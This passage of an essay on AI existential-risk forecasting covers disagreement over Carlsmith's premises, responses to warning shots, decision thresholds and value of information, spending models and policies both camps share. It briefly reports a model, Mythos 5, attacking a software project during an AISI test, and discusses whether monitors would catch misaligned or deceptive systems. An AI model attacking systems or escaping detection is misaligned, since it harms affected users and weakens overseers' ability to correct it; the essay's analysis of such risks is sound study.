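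Bates concluded that there is no point trying to convince non-experts that alignment is tricky, because they already agree. In Bates's sketch, people who aren't worried think of AI the way they think of virus research. They expect somebody to do something stupid and start a pandemic, but they also expect somebody else to invent a vaccine.

The survey is weak evidence about experts in general. Respondents chose to take part, and the experts were self-described, some claiming only marginal expertise. Bates also suspected that people who find AI worrying are more likely to become experts, in which case the difference may not come from what they learned. The gap is small too, since both groups think the risk is substantial. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% might have quite different reasons for disagreeing with them. Still, the superforecasters, who are far less worried, also differ from Carlsmith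 mainly on the later premises.

### Killing everyone and society's response

Jhrosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. Two of them concern correction: whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how adequately society would respond to the danger.

They didn't estimate how much each source contributes, but the forecasts of mass death give a rough idea of the first source's share. About a third of the log gap between the camps concerns what happens after most people have died. The rest concerns whether a disaster of that size happens at all, which depends partly on society's response.

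How hard it would be to kill everyone matters less for Carlsmith's premise than for estimates of extinction. People in remote places might survive almost any attack and still have no say in what happens next. A sceptic who points to those survivors has a good reason to give extinction a low probability, but needs another reason to think that humanity would keep or regain power.

The camps also started from different assumptions about how the world changes. The sceptics tended to assume that it usually changes slowly, which would give people time to deal with each problem as it appears. The concerned participants were thinking of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. If that comparison is right, people have to respond competently before AI becomes much more capable than they are.

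Expectations about the response to AI risk can change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Those three went from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. The third participant thought it somewhat likely that at least the EU and the US would adopt regulation that meaningfully reduced the risk.

If nothing else in their reasoning changed, these three people cut their estimates of the chance that correction fails by a half, a fifth and a seventh. But the first participant said public attention was only part of the explanation. Even halving an estimate of 60% closes only 11% of the gap, on a log scale, between that estimate and the sceptics' final median of 0.12%.

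### Sleepwalking into disaster

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argues that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, a tendency Schubert calls sleepwalk bias. Examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Schubert suggests that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because forecasters often confuse predictions with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts.

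Suppose someone thinks the risk is 40% if nobody acts, and that there is a 50% chance that people will act and remove it. The 40% is a warning about inaction, and their overall prediction should be 20%. Marcus Williams's reported 70% is explicitly a warning of this kind, because it assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

Confusing the two could easily explain a twofold gap, but it could explain a hundredfold gap only if people averted the disaster 99% of the time. Schubert claims much less than that, and accepts that people who study existential risk may already have allowed for the bias, or even overcorrected for it.

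Readers replied by citing disasters that happened despite warnings, such as climate change, the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. One reader pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to collect. Past disasters are also a biased guide to extinction, because nobody would be alive to look back on a failure to prevent it.

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, expects the response to AI to be incompetent. He treats COVID-19 as a practice run. Even after a pandemic that killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, governments didn't ban gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses more dangerous. He thinks such a ban should be far easier than controlling AI, because only a few researchers want to do this research, whereas enormous commercial interests favour AI, and because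 the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract.

Soares has some sympathy for the reply that sensible advisers will be more senior in 20 years, but he doubts that advisers have much effect. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, similarly says it would not be surprising if humanity reacted to a large, frightening warning with half-hearted measures or ones that backfired.

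In his earlier exchange with Soares, Carlsmith imagined a much more alarming warning shot, in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon, and people regain control only by turning off the whole internet. He expected the reaction to include bans on research, and perhaps threats to bomb any country that builds a large enough computing cluster. He pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, two accidents that did far less damage than COVID-19.

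Commenters on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* listed threats that governments had handled better, including chemical weapons, nuclear proliferation and ozone-depleting CFCs. One recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had little value in wars between major powers, and industry could replace CFCs fairly easily.

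Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because many countries had good reasons to want them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop their spread and had enough influence over smaller countries to do so. AI is at least as desirable, and it also makes money for the companies that build it.

Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, noted that governments sometimes act before any disaster, for example by tracking asteroids. All these cases were chosen to support one side or the other, so they can't show how often governments respond well. They suggest the response depends heavily on how much people want the dangerous thing, so the response to AI may be weaker because many people want it. A visible AI attack with an obvious culprit would probably provoke a stronger response than a pandemic did, but that would help only if the attack happened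 while people could still stop AI.

Warning shots could also help without government action. One commenter thought their main value would be to show that the risk is real, which would attract more people to alignment research and make AI companies more willing to adopt particular safety techniques.

### What responses to a warning show

Mythos 5's attack on a software project in July 2026 was a small warning shot. AISI contained it quickly and Anthropic searched for similar cases, which is evidence against the idea that institutions ignore warnings. But AISI was running the test, so stopping the attack was much easier than stopping a system that someone else controls. METR also doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If METR is right, correction in time is less likely, because people can't correct a problem they haven't noticed.

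Some wider responses would be stronger evidence than others about whether correction will succeed. A developer that shelved a finished model after it failed safety tests would be giving up money and perhaps its lead over competitors. An observer might think such a decision is twice as likely if correction will succeed as if it will fail. If that observer had put the chance of failure at 40%, the decision should lower the estimate to 25%.

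One careful developer is not enough, though. If each of ten developers independently had a 95% chance of being this careful, the chance that all ten would be is about 60%. Competition could make matters worse, because each developer that holds back leaves more of the market to the others.

Public calls to slow AI development require much less sacrifice than shelving a product. They show that people have noticed the danger, but Soares's argument is about what happens after that. International agreements without binding limits are also weak evidence, because optimists might have predicted them as a first step and pessimists as a substitute for action. Carlsmith's comparison with climate change shows how long correction can take after people notice a problem. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss the problem at the highest levels in the late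 1960s, and it was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021.

The optimists would have much better evidence if developers obeyed binding limits at a real cost, and Soares would have it if governments failed to act after an AI had done serious, undisputed harm.

### Why correction is hard to separate from alignment difficulty

The timing of a response affects which of Carlsmith's premises it counts against. If testing exposes a misaligned model and its developer shelves it, the model was not attractive enough to use, which counts against premise 3. If people discover the same fault after release and withdraw the model, that counts against premise 4 or 5. Two people could be equally confident that someone will catch the fault but lower their probabilities for different premises.

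Alignment difficulty also affects how well correction works. Shutting down one system helps only temporarily if nobody knows how to build a safer replacement. Defenders may want help from aligned AI, and if aligned AI is expensive or less capable, they will be at a disadvantage against developers who take more risks.

Here are two hypothetical people who both give premise 3 the same probability, but expect alignment to be hard in different ways.

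| If alignment is hard, how hard? | Chance that correction fails (both agree) | Priya's chance of this level | Jonas's chance of this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early failures show people how to fix it | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Fixes only hide the problem | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Overall chance that correction fails | | 17% | 66% |

Jonas's figure for correction is almost four times Priya's. A log split would attribute the whole gap to premise 5, even though they disagree only about alignment and would expect the same response from society in either case.

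The 2022 survey may contain the same effect. It asked whether aligned AI would at first be "much harder" to build, but not how much harder, and some respondents had different ideas of what alignment meant. If the experts imagined a harder problem than the non-experts did, their extra pessimism would show up in their answers about permanent disempowerment. Some of the 62% share attributed to that premise would then be due to alignment difficulty. A new survey could measure how much by asking each person for the chance of permanent disempowerment at several stated levels of difficulty.

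## Which premises change what should be done

Suppose someone could find out either how hard alignment is or how well people would respond to misaligned AI, but not both. They would do better to choose the question whose answer might change what they do, even if the other answer would change their risk estimate more.

The decision value of information is how much better a choice is expected to turn out if the person making it learns the answer to a question first. If V(a) is how good option a turns out to be, then

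decision value = E[maxₐ E[V(a) | answer]] − maxₐ E[V(a)]

The first term is the expected result of choosing after learning the answer, and the second is the expected result of choosing now. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that the difference is never negative for an agent that learns its true goals. The same reasoning applies to any free answer, because a person who learns it can still pick whatever they would have picked without it. If the same option is best whatever the answer is, the decision value is zero.

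### Action thresholds

Imagine a policy that would halve the risk of catastrophe and whose costs are as bad as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. It pays if half the risk is more than 0.1%, so anyone who puts the risk above 0.2% should support it. More generally, a policy that removes a fraction f of the risk P at a cost c is worth adopting if

P × f > c

and its threshold is c/f. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 25% should both support the example policy. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, with medians of 0.12% and 20%, should disagree about it. By the sceptics' figure it would save only 0.06%, which is less than it costs.

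Someone whose estimate is 0.118%, just below the sceptics' median, would reject the policy based on what they know now. But they could learn the answer to one of two questions before deciding.

| Answer | Chance | New estimate | Gain from the policy, minus its cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 10% | 1% | +0.4% | Adopt |
| Alignment is not hard | 90% | 0.02% | −0.09% | Reject |
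| Other question: yes | 50% | 0.18% | −0.01% | Reject |
| Other question: no | 50% | 0.056% | −0.072% | Reject |

The alignment question has a 10% chance of leading to a choice that is better by 0.4%, so it is worth 0.04% of a catastrophe. The other question is worth nothing, because neither answer moves the estimate across the 0.2% threshold. Yet its informativeness score would be about 1.9% of an oracle's, higher than the sceptics' median for any of the institute's questions about 2030.

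The institute's median pair, Blake and Yael, show the same mismatch. The answer to their best question, about evaluators finding dangerous abilities in AI, would move Yael's estimate from 22.9% to either 30.5% or 19.4%, but she would support the example policy in every case, so the answer has no value to her for that choice. It would move Blake's estimate only slightly, from 0.20% to either 0.22% or 0.196%, but it could decide whether he supports the policy because his current estimate is exactly on the threshold.

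A different policy would make the question valuable to Yael. If a policy that halved the risk cost as much as a 12% chance of catastrophe, the threshold for adopting it would be 24%. She would reject that policy today but adopt it after a "yes", so the answer is worth about 1% of a catastrophe to her. A question's decision value therefore depends on which options are available.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of AI extinction are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. Thresholds partly answer this objection, because a government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below the threshold. Someone who can only narrow the risk to between 1% and 50% still knows enough to support the example policy. But the objection holds for anyone whose range is 0.01% to 1%, because that range includes the threshold.

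### A threshold for public spending

The 0.1% cost in the example is invented, but in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) tries to work out what reducing the risk is worth. He starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

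In Jones's model, the best share of output to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where δ is the extinction risk, v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. His central case has a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half, and a full year's output would buy half of that possible reduction. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of output every year. If the risk is 0.5%, it recommends 8.3%.

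In the model, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk falls below about 0.24%. This threshold depends heavily on how effective the spending is. If a year's output bought only a tenth of the possible reduction in risk, instead of half, the threshold would rise to about 1.6%, and someone who put the risk at 1% should spend nothing. Jones likewise finds that spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and the ways to reduce it are ineffective.

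Nobody has good data on how effective the spending would be (η), and Jones tries values across almost the whole possible range. In the equation, a tenfold error in η matters as much as a tenfold error in the risk. Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters estimated the risk carefully, but they didn't have to estimate η to assess Carlsmith's premises.

### Low estimates and strong action

People with fairly low estimates sometimes want a strong response. Jhrosenberg and colleagues report that one sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought policy should be the same for a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as for a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The comparison was about mass death, not extinction. The sceptics' median estimate for that outcome was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, so this participant's reasoning would imply the same policy at either median.

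The claim that policy should be the same despite different risk estimates is too strong, though. If a policy halves the risk, someone who puts the risk at 1% should accept a cost of up to 0.5% of what is at stake, and someone who puts it at 25% should accept up to 12.5%. They should both support the policy if it costs less than 0.5%, and disagree if it costs between 0.5% and 12.5%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues for a low estimate but accepts a version of the same point. Bates thinks many cheap ways to reduce the risk are still unfunded, so it hardly matters yet whether the risk is 1% or 10%. The difference will matter once funders have paid for them.

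The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, and calls for much more effort to reduce it. He thinks that a misaligned superintelligence is likelier than a car accident to kill the average reader, and urges people to take jobs in alignment. His estimate comes from five ways that humanity might escape, each conditional on the earlier ones failing:

- people never build superintelligent agents (10%)
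- ordinary training is enough to align them (70%)
- better alignment methods work (70%)
- people catch dangerous AI in time and shut it down (60%)
- AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%)

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this figure is low partly because it assumes people will act. The fourth escape involves a worldwide ban, and the first could also involve one. Harms thinks it is a mistake to give a low estimate because humanity might stop, since whether to stop is what people have to decide.

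The objection matters a lot for thresholds. Without the fourth escape, the same figures give a risk of 6.5% rather than 2.6%. A government deciding whether to prepare for a shutdown needs to compare the risk if it prepares with the risk if it doesn't. The 2.6% figure is an average that already includes a guess about what governments will do, so it is neither of these. If every government treated 2.6% as low enough to ignore, the guess would be wrong and the risk would be closer to 6.5%.

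### Premises that barely move the estimate

Whether anyone could enforce a pause in AI development may have little effect on a forecast but a large effect on policy. Suppose the risk is 10% without a pause and 4% with one that every developer obeys. If only the careful developers obey, the careless ones take the lead and the risk is 12%. Suppose also that the pause itself does as much harm as a 2% chance of catastrophe.

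A forecaster who gives a pause only a 5% chance would put the total risk at 9.7% if a pause is enforceable and 10.1% if it isn't. For a government that could start one, though, an enforceable pause is a net gain of four percentage points and an unenforceable one is a net loss of four. If the two are equally likely, finding out which is true before deciding is worth an average of two percentage points, 50 times as much as the alignment question was worth in the earlier example. These numbers are invented, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

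The source of the danger also affects what should be done. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% excludes deliberate misuse, which Harms notes he puts at about 8%. Cutting the risk from misalignment by a tenth would lower his total by 0.26 percentage points, while cutting the risk from misuse by a tenth would lower it by 0.8. If he swapped the two figures, his total would stay the same but his priorities should reverse. Bates separated misuse from loss of control in the survey because the two call for very different funding strategies.

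People who agree about the danger can still favor different laws because they disagree about how much time remains. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that regulation should start with transparency, which would give lawmakers the evidence to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that Amodei also expected powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time for a second round of laws. If the two rounds would take four years, two people who both put the eventual risk at 10% could disagree about the plan, because it would finish in time if such AI is ten years away but not if it is two years away.

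The speed of safety research affects how long to wait before launching a superintelligent system. Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live. Each of them therefore has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch if it is delayed by a year. Suppose a launch today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. If a year of research would cut that to 15%, the chance of surviving the launch rises from 80% to 85%, a relative gain of about 6%, and waiting is worthwhile. If it would cut the risk only to 19%, the relative gain is about 1% and waiting isn't worthwhile. Two people who agree on today's 20% risk could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to wait if they expect research to progress at different speeds.

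Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. With fast progress, a short wait removes most of the danger, and with slow progress, a long wait achieves little. The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

The right choice also depends on whether each option leaves room to use what people learn later. According to *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009), a paper in mathematical economics, someone who expects to learn more should take a smaller first step than someone who doesn't, if larger first steps reduce the value of the later information. Publishing a model's weights fits this description, since nobody can take them back if tests a year later show that the model is dangerous. Waiting also does irreversible harm if people die of diseases that AI would have cured, so the argument doesn't always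 favour delay.

### Choosing what to research

In a single chain of premises, cutting any premise's probability by a tenth cuts the total by a tenth. Researchers therefore can't use sensitivity alone to choose which premise to work on. They also need to know how much each project would lower its premise's probability and what the project would cost. The projects in this table are invented, but the premises and the starting total of 5.1% are Carlsmith's.

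| Project | Premise it lowers | Fall in total risk | Cost | Fall per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Alignment difficulty, from 40% to 38% | 0.26 points | $100 million | 0.26 points |
| Emergency planning | Humanity loses power, from 40% to 36% | 0.51 points | $400 million | 0.13 points |
| Better specialized tools, as a substitute for APS systems | Incentives, from 80% to 79% | 0.06 points | $10 million | 0.64 points |

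The third project is the best value, although a one-point change in its premise changes the total only half as much as a one-point change in either of the other premises. The project might not be able to use more than $10 million. If so, a funder with more to spend should put the next $100 million into alignment research.

All three projects change a premise. Whether that is more useful than learning about a premise depends on how close someone is to a threshold. For the person at 0.118%, learning whether alignment is hard was worth 0.04% of a catastrophe, while making alignment a tenth less likely to be hard would avert only about 0.01%, so they should fund better evidence. Someone at 20% already supports the policy that halves the risk, which leaves 10%. Making alignment a tenth less likely to be hard would avert a further 1%, but learning whether it is hard would be worth nothing to them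 unless an answer could bring their estimate below 0.2%, so they should fund solutions.

Some research both provides evidence about a premise and reduces risk directly. For example, a test that detects deception in AI systems provides evidence about how hard alignment is, and it also helps developers avoid using deceptive systems. Forecasting when AI will arrive only provides evidence, but that evidence can still help someone choose between quick and slow projects.

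*'Dissolving' AI Risk* recommends moving resources away from questions such as when AI will arrive and towards questions such as whether alignment will be easy and whether people could contain a misaligned AI. The case for studying containment is reasonable, since answers to that question varied a lot and helped to separate the simulated low-risk worlds from the high-risk ones. But the essay can't show that arrival dates matter less, because its model assumes that AGI has already arrived, so differences in arrival dates can't explain any of the spread in its results.

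Bates asked respondents when they expected AGI, and found no significant difference in the other answers between those who said before 2070 and those who said later. But only seven of the 42 expected it after 2070, so the survey could easily have missed a difference. In Bates's second model, the risk was also much lower if AGI arrived later.

The essay is more convincing on what people would do differently. Bates suggests that in a high-risk world, society might give up much of AI's economic benefit to avoid losing control. In a low-risk world, it might treat AI as it treats natural pandemics, mostly trusting countries not to take stupid risks and then spending heavily if something goes wrong. Bates says that finding out which world is real could save trillions of dollars on unneeded protection, but this is true only if society would otherwise spend those trillions. If it would otherwise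 spend little, finding out is valuable because it might show that society should spend more.

Funders have paid for such analyses, including Carlsmith's report and the adversarial collaboration. The Future Fund came closest to publishing an action threshold, with its 3% example.

The Forecasting Research Institute says that its 2022 forecasting tournament also helped to inspire a grant programme for better AI benchmarks at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The forecasters had expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks explained little of the disagreement about AI's impact. The institute also says that its work has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, but most of the details are confidential.

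No funder or laboratory seems to have publicly ranked projects by how much each premise contributes to the risk, or by decision value. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), which the charity SoGive commissioned some years earlier, reviews several ways to set a minimum cost-effectiveness for grants. NunoSempere now doubts that such work is worth the effort, given how idiosyncratic funding institutions are. If he is right, better analysis would change few grants even where its calculated decision value is high.

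### Policies that opposing camps share

If cheap policies have low thresholds, people with very different estimates should be able to agree on them. A group of writers tested this in 2025. Three of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Two others, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts change as gradual as that brought by electricity or the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

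Members of both groups spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. They then published a list of what they agree on in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training, governments to hire people who understand the technology, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of critical infrastructure or government decisions.

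These policies are less burdensome than a long pause, so a lower estimate of the risk is enough to justify them, which is consistent with the two sides agreeing on them. Several would also produce information. Both sides think that very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and disclosure would help to show whether it is happening. They are also working together on measurements that would show early which side's forecast is coming true.

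The two groups agree less about what would be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan think that ways of controlling AI other than alignment will help to manage its effects. The *AI 2027* writers agree about weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. The joint list published in Asterisk doesn't include a pause or a limit on AI capabilities. It comes from a handful of people who volunteered to look for agreement, so it is weak evidence of whether legislators or companies would accept the same policies.

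A year later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sorted responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Neither criterion includes the probability of catastrophe. They point out that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics believe superintelligence would overcome those obstacles, so these critics concentrate on slowing AI down.

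Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid progress, but they want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they treat alignment as one defence among several. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could favour either slowing AI or building resilience, depending on how much difference each would make.

### Values and trust

Some people think that values and trust divide the camps more than probabilities do. In the condition P × f > c, forecasters argue about P, the size of the risk. Trust mostly affects f, the fraction of the risk that a policy would remove, and values affect c, how bad the policy's downsides are.

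Suppose two people both put the risk at 5% and are considering a licensing agency for AI, whose downsides would be as bad as a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. One expects the agency to halve the risk, lowering it by 2.5 percentage points. The other expects AI companies to gain control of the agency, so that it removes only a fiftieth of the risk, or 0.1 percentage points. The first should support the agency and the second should oppose it, though a survey of risk estimates would record them as agreeing. Their disagreement about trust is a disagreement about what will happen, so evidence of how often companies have captured similar agencies could help to settle it.

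Differences in values are harder to settle in this way. Bostrom's simplest model compares how long people alive today would live if superintelligence were launched immediately or never launched. If a successful launch raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching gives them longer lives on average as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If a successful launch raises it only to 60 years, the threshold is 33%. The title of a follow-up post warns against reading the result as advice: *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is “acceptable”*. The model ignores the option of waiting and gives no weight to future generations. Someone who cares about future generations might refuse to launch at a 1% risk, so a difference in values alone can move the threshold by a factor of almost 100.

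Values may make little difference to whether cheaper policies are justified. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes, even without giving great weight to the distant future. Jones reaches a similar conclusion while giving future generations no weight. Values matter more for a pause lasting decades, which could deprive many people alive today of the chance of a longer life.

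*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that when philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is often unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. One way to find out is to ask whether they would support a given policy if their estimate of the risk were ten times as high. If they still wouldn't, their estimate isn't the reason they oppose it.

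Koçak and colleagues traced only 11% of the root disagreements about existential risk in podcast interviews to value judgements. This seems to be limited evidence against the idea that values divide the camps, because most of the argument in those interviews was about what AI will do. Values would probably come up more often if an interviewer asked guests how much they would give up to reduce the risk.

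People can also be unsure of their own values. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that standard results on the value of information assume a person's options and values are already settled. They prove that, under broad conditions, stopping to refine one's values also has positive expected value. So if someone puts the risk at 10% but can't decide how much future generations matter, thinking about future generations may help them more in deciding whether to support a long pause in AI development than revising the 10% would.
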